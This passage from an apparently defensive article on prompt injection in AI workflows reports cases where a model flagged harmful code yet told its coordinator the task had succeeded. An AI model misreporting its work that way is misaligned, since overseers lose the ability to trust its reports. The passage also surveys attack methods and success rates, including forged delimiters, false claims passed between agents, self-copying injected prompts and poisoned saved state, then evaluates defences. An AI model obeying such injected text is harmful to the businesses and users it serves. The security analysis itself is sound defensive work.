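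Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, got a very different result with the same version of Jev. They placed an attacker's request in a tool's output in 510 cases, and Jev chose the attacker's action in 1.8% of them, or 3.5% after an automated search for better wording. Jev may have resisted because the requests were unrelated to the user's task and usually appeared inside a longer text. The attack succeeded in only 1 of the 468 cases where Jev had started with a clear preference for a safe action, compared with 4 of the 29 where the attacker had written most of the text. A support ticket consists almost entirely of the customer's own words, and the false claim concerns the very thing the model has to decide. The refund workflow therefore seems closer to the experiments with high success rates.

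### Why delimiters do not bind a model

Correct escaping stops a parser from reading any part of a value as code, but a model has no equivalent step. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) explains that a model has to infer whether a piece of text is context or an instruction to follow. Quotation marks, tags and headings such as "customer message" can guide that inference, but so can the customer's text.

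Yao and colleagues measured how much such evidence helps by comparing a request with no protection, a brief warning that the article was untrusted, and explicit rules combined with markers around the article. The table shows how often the note that claimed certainty still produced the attacker's label.

| Model | No protection | Brief warning | Rules and markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 100% | 99% | 33% with the rules after the question, 3% with the same rules in a system message |
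| Kimi-K3 | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 99% | 2% |

(A system message is the part of a request reserved for the developer's instructions. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash received their rules there.)

Rules and markers are worth using, since they changed accuracy on ordinary articles by no more than one percentage point. But an attacker who knows the markers can forge them. When Yao and colleagues wrote a false closing marker before the note, gpt-6-luna gave the attacker's label in 89% of cases when the rules came after the question and in 3–4% when they were in a system message. An engine could strip its own markers from every ticket, which would prevent the forgery but not the original attack. A rule against following instructions doesn't clearly cover a flawed argument, which contains no instructions. Hu and colleagues left defences against such arguments for future work.

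### From one step's summary to another step's prompt

The classifying step also writes `summary`, which the condition ignores. Suppose a later step drafts the reply to the customer, and the shop has given its model tools so that it can settle small complaints:

```yaml
draft_reply:
  prompt: |
    Reply to this customer and resolve the problem.
    Case summary: {{ summary }}
  tools: [look_up_order, issue_voucher]
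```

A customer writes that a supervisor has promised them a voucher for 200 euros. The first model summarises the ticket as "Cracked kettle lid; supervisor approved a 200 euro voucher." The engine inserts this summary as a value and renders the template once, so no code can run. But the second model receives the claim inside the shop's own prompt, in the shop's style, with no sign that it came from a customer. Any markers around the ticket in the first prompt are gone. The second model has a tool for issuing vouchers, which the first model lacked, and may then issue this one.

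In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studied this problem in AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three frameworks in which several models work together, using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models. In the basic attack, a user asks the system to open a file containing a false error message, which says that the file must be run before anyone can view it. The model that opens the file passes the message on, and the coordinating model mistakes it for an ordinary status report and has another model run the file.

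The attack, delivered through a web page, led to code execution in 45–64% of runs, depending on the framework and its settings, compared with 0–1% for older injection texts. In some runs, a model identified the code as harmful but the system executed it anyway. For example, one model added a warning to the code but reported success to the coordinator, which then had the code run.

One of AutoGen's modes calls the models in a fixed order, as many workflow graphs do. The attack succeeded in an average of 58% of those runs, the same as in a mode where a model chooses which one runs next. Fixing the order gave no protection because the sequence included a model that could run code. The refund workflow has no such step, so similar injected text could at worst lead to misuse of the payment and the voucher.

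A direct repeat of this experiment on current models is hard to find. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) also used older models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3). It tested a six-agent pipeline for analysing financial documents against 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts for each. The highest success rates among the three models were 48% for instructions hidden in documents, 36% for misleading output passed from one agent to the next, and 32% for attempts to make the coordinator choose the wrong agent.

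*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports 1,080 attack runs with three models. Every kind of attack succeeded more than 60% of the time, and attacks that put false content in the plan that the other agents follow succeeded 81–86% of the time. The results varied much more between kinds of attack than between models, and the paper concludes that the structure of the pipeline matters most. Three models are a narrow basis for that conclusion, and experiments on newer models show large differences between them.

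*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) used 16 cooperating AI agents instead of human attackers. The agents had up to 320 attempts per scenario to make a model call an unrelated tool. They succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, and in 99 against each of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers had switched off the Gemini models' external defences, so Google's products should do better.

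The two sets of numbers can be reconciled by accounting for repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, a 0.5% chance of success per attempt would give about an 80% chance of at least one success in 320 attempts. A customer who sends one hostile ticket to a shop with a strong model will therefore probably fail, but someone who can open many accounts and watch which tickets get paid has a much better chance. Both studies tested one model at a time, so neither shows what happens when a summary no longer contains any sign of where its text came from.

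*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports weaker results. Prompt injection mostly failed to extract a secret from a group of three agents. One revealed it, but the other two didn't repeat it. In another test, a prompt failed in all five trials when the researchers sent it once, but succeeded in three of five when they repeated it up to 15 times. These are too few trials to estimate success rates reliably.

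### Loops and saved state

Many workflows contain loops, so models may read the same injected text more than once. For example, when one model drafts a reply and another reviews it, both may read the customer's text in every round, so an instruction that fails in the first round may succeed in the second.

Injected text can also influence the exit condition. If the loop ends when the reviewer sets `approved` to true, a sentence in the ticket might make the reviewer approve a bad draft at once or reject every draft. Paul and Nandy stopped a coordinator from ending a compromised workflow in 24% of attempts. Conductor permits up to 500 iterations, so a loop with two model calls per round could make 1,000 calls for a single ticket.

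An iteration limit caps that cost only if the engine keeps the count. If the workflow stores the count in its state, any step that can write to that state can reset it. The workflow's author also has to decide what happens at the limit. Sending the ticket to a person is safe, but accepting the latest draft lets an attacker get a draft through by keeping the loop going until it reaches the limit.

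An injection can affect later runs through state that the engine saves. If the shop stores each `summary` in the customer's record and shows it to the model with the next ticket, a false sentence about a standing right to refunds will reach the model from the shop's own database, even after the original ticket is deleted. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case in which an attacker added a record to a job site's database. When another user asked the site's chatbot about vacancies, the record made the chatbot answer that there were none.

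Injected text can also include an instruction for the model to copy it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the attacker's prompt contains a goal and an instruction to store the whole prompt in memory and insert it into every document the agent creates. Another agent that reads such a document may do the same. In tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 72–80% of the documents that carried the attack contained the copying instruction word for word. This attack was weaker than a version in which an outside server supplied the text again at each step.

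*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that a poisoned web page can influence a research agent's later searches and so bring in more of the attacker's material. If the workflow publishes its report, other agents may find it and use it as a source. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) finds that documented attacks have grown from two stages to as many as five, and describes two attacks that made a single injection persist across sessions.

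### Restricting what a step may return

The simplest defence is the fixed list of permitted values that also keeps quotation marks out of conditions. If `category` has to be "refund", "billing" or "technical", it can't carry a sentence into the next prompt. The refund and reply steps would receive the category the model chose and nothing else from the customer's message.

Limiting the model to a fixed list of answers doesn't make its choice correct, because the attacker's preferred answer is on the list. The shop has to permit "refund", for example, or it couldn't process refunds. Birur and colleagues tested models whose outputs all came from fixed lists. For 77.2% of the decisions that gpt-6-luna had made correctly, separate attacks could force every wrong answer on the list. For the most robust model, Jev 1.14, the share was 20.2%.

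A typed interface may make attacks more likely to succeed. The attacks succeeded in 88.2% of cases when gpt-6-luna answered through OpenAI's interface for typed decisions, compared with 76.5% through ordinary chat and 59.9% through chat with more reasoning. The fixed options may not be the cause, because the interfaces also differed in other ways, including how much the attacker could learn from each answer.

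The defence makes the workflow less flexible. The shop could replace `summary` with a product and a defect from two lists, but then the reply couldn't mention that the kettle was a wedding present. That loss is worth accepting for any step whose output goes to a model with tools, but the free-text summary is probably worth keeping for a step that only writes text for a person to check.

### Recording where values came from

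An engine can also label each value with the name of everyone whose text influenced it. When a step reads labelled values, its outputs inherit their labels. In the refund workflow, `category`, `confidence` and `summary` would all carry the label "customer", while a delivery date from the order database would carry "shop". The payment step could then run only if every value that led to it came from the shop.

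Under this rule the refund condition could never trigger a payment by itself. This is inconvenient, but it exposes a real problem in the design, since the customer has been supplying the evidence for their own refund. The labels also tend to spread. After a few steps almost everything is labeled "customer", and the shop has to decide which checks are good enough to remove the label. Comparing an order number with the database is good enough, but asking another model whether the text looks safe is not.

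Kurakin and colleagues mention FIDES among several designs that apply systems security principles to agents. FIDES tracks labels for trustworthiness and secrecy and checks them against fixed rules before the agent calls a tool. The check runs in ordinary code, so persuasive text has no effect on it.

Paul and Nandy tested a simpler form of record-keeping, in which each message between agents carries a cryptographic signature and a history of the agents that contributed to it. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against this and three other defences, depending on where the injected text entered.

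| Defence | User input | Tool output | Messages between agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a history | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filtering of every message | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Detection of unusual communication | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

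Signing had a large effect on attacks through messages between agents but none on attacks through text that came in through a tool. It is unclear why signing worked so well between agents, since a signature proves which agent sent a message, but an agent that has read a false claim will sign that too. The filter's result is equally puzzling, because it examined every message between agents, yet the success rate of attacks through those messages was still 31%. Paul and Nandy report a combined success rate of 4.2%, although the figures in the last row average about 3%.

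All four defences together added 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second workflow, and the filter flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. However, the attackers used a fixed set of texts, and Paul and Nandy expect that attackers who adapt to the defences would do better.

### Keeping untrusted text away from tools

In the voucher example, one model both reads a customer's claim and can call a tool that gives away money. An engine can split these roles between two models, as in CaMeL, another design that Kurakin and colleagues cite. The first model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. The second, which has no tools, reads untrusted documents and returns values, such as a date or an address, for the program to use as data. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the rules before each tool call.

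An injected sentence can't add a step, because the program already exists when the second model reads the sentence. This protection comes from the system's structure, so it doesn't depend on how often a model resists injection. But the second model can still return a false value. If the program sends a document to an address found in an email, the attacker can try to supply that address, and only the interpreter's rules can stop the document from going there.

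A workflow engine already has part of CaMeL's design, since the workflow's author fixes the steps in advance. The refund workflow still goes wrong because a false value decides which of two permitted steps runs. CaMeL's structure wouldn't prevent that unless the shop also wrote a rule against paying refunds based on a customer's claim.

A 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collects design patterns of this kind for individual agents. Paul and Nandy object that these patterns don't address what happens when one agent trusts another's output. The shop could meet that objection by giving no tools to the model that drafts the reply and having ordinary code use the order record to decide about vouchers. The assistant could then no longer settle unusual complaints by itself.

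### Separate permissions for reading and writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents on software projects, separates the permissions instead. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes four stages:

1. The engine cleans up the text of an issue or comment, for instance by removing links to unapproved sites.
2. The agent reads the project with read-only permissions. If it wants to post a comment or propose a change to the code, it can only save a request.
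3. A separate job, also without write access, looks for leaked secrets and malicious changes in the saved requests. If it finds any, the workflow stops.
4. Further jobs carry out the approved requests. Each has only the permission for its own task, so the job that posts comments can't change code.

Even a completely compromised agent can't change the project directly, but it can request a harmful comment or code change, which will go through if it passes the checks. By default, the third stage also relies on a model, which runs on the same AI engine as the agent but with a security prompt. Since a second LLM made the same mistake almost every time in Yao and colleagues' experiment, this check may fail when the agent does. Workflow authors can add conventional scanners, which don't follow instructions. GitHub also lets them limit the number of requests, so one injection can't create hundreds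 of code proposals.

The table shows that restricted permissions stop some attacks but not others. According to Paul and Nandy, limiting tools by role stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role and added no delay. Yet 34% of the attacks through tool output still succeeded, because an agent can do harm with the tools it needs for its job. The payment step in the refund workflow, for example, must be able to pay, but the shop can have that step check in code that the order exists, that the amount doesn't exceed its price and that nobody has refunded it already.

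### Approval by a person

The shop can ask a person before taking a step that nobody can undo. But workflows often send only uncertain decisions to staff, and an attack can make a wrong decision look certain. *One Word Opens the Gate* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) studied this problem in decision models that guard AI agents. Under attack, the guards wrongly let 60% of cases through. Sending the least certain 10% of all decisions to a reviewer lowered that only to 54%. After an attack had reversed a decision, the margin between the options was about as wide as before.

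Reviewers may well catch the attack if they read the original message. The texts in Birur and colleagues' study openly stated the answer they wanted, so a reviewer who opened the ticket would see an odd sentence claiming the refund was already approved. A reviewer who saw only the model's summary and a confidence of 0.95 would have little reason to refuse the refund. The approval screen should therefore show the customer's own words and the order record.

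Staff time is limited, and an attacker can waste it by making the model unsure about ordinary tickets. It makes more sense to choose cases for staff review by how much a mistake would cost. The shop could let code pay refunds of up to 20 euros if the order record shows a recent delivery and no earlier refund, and send everything else to staff, whatever the model's confidence. A customer who deceives the model could then gain at most 20 euros per order.
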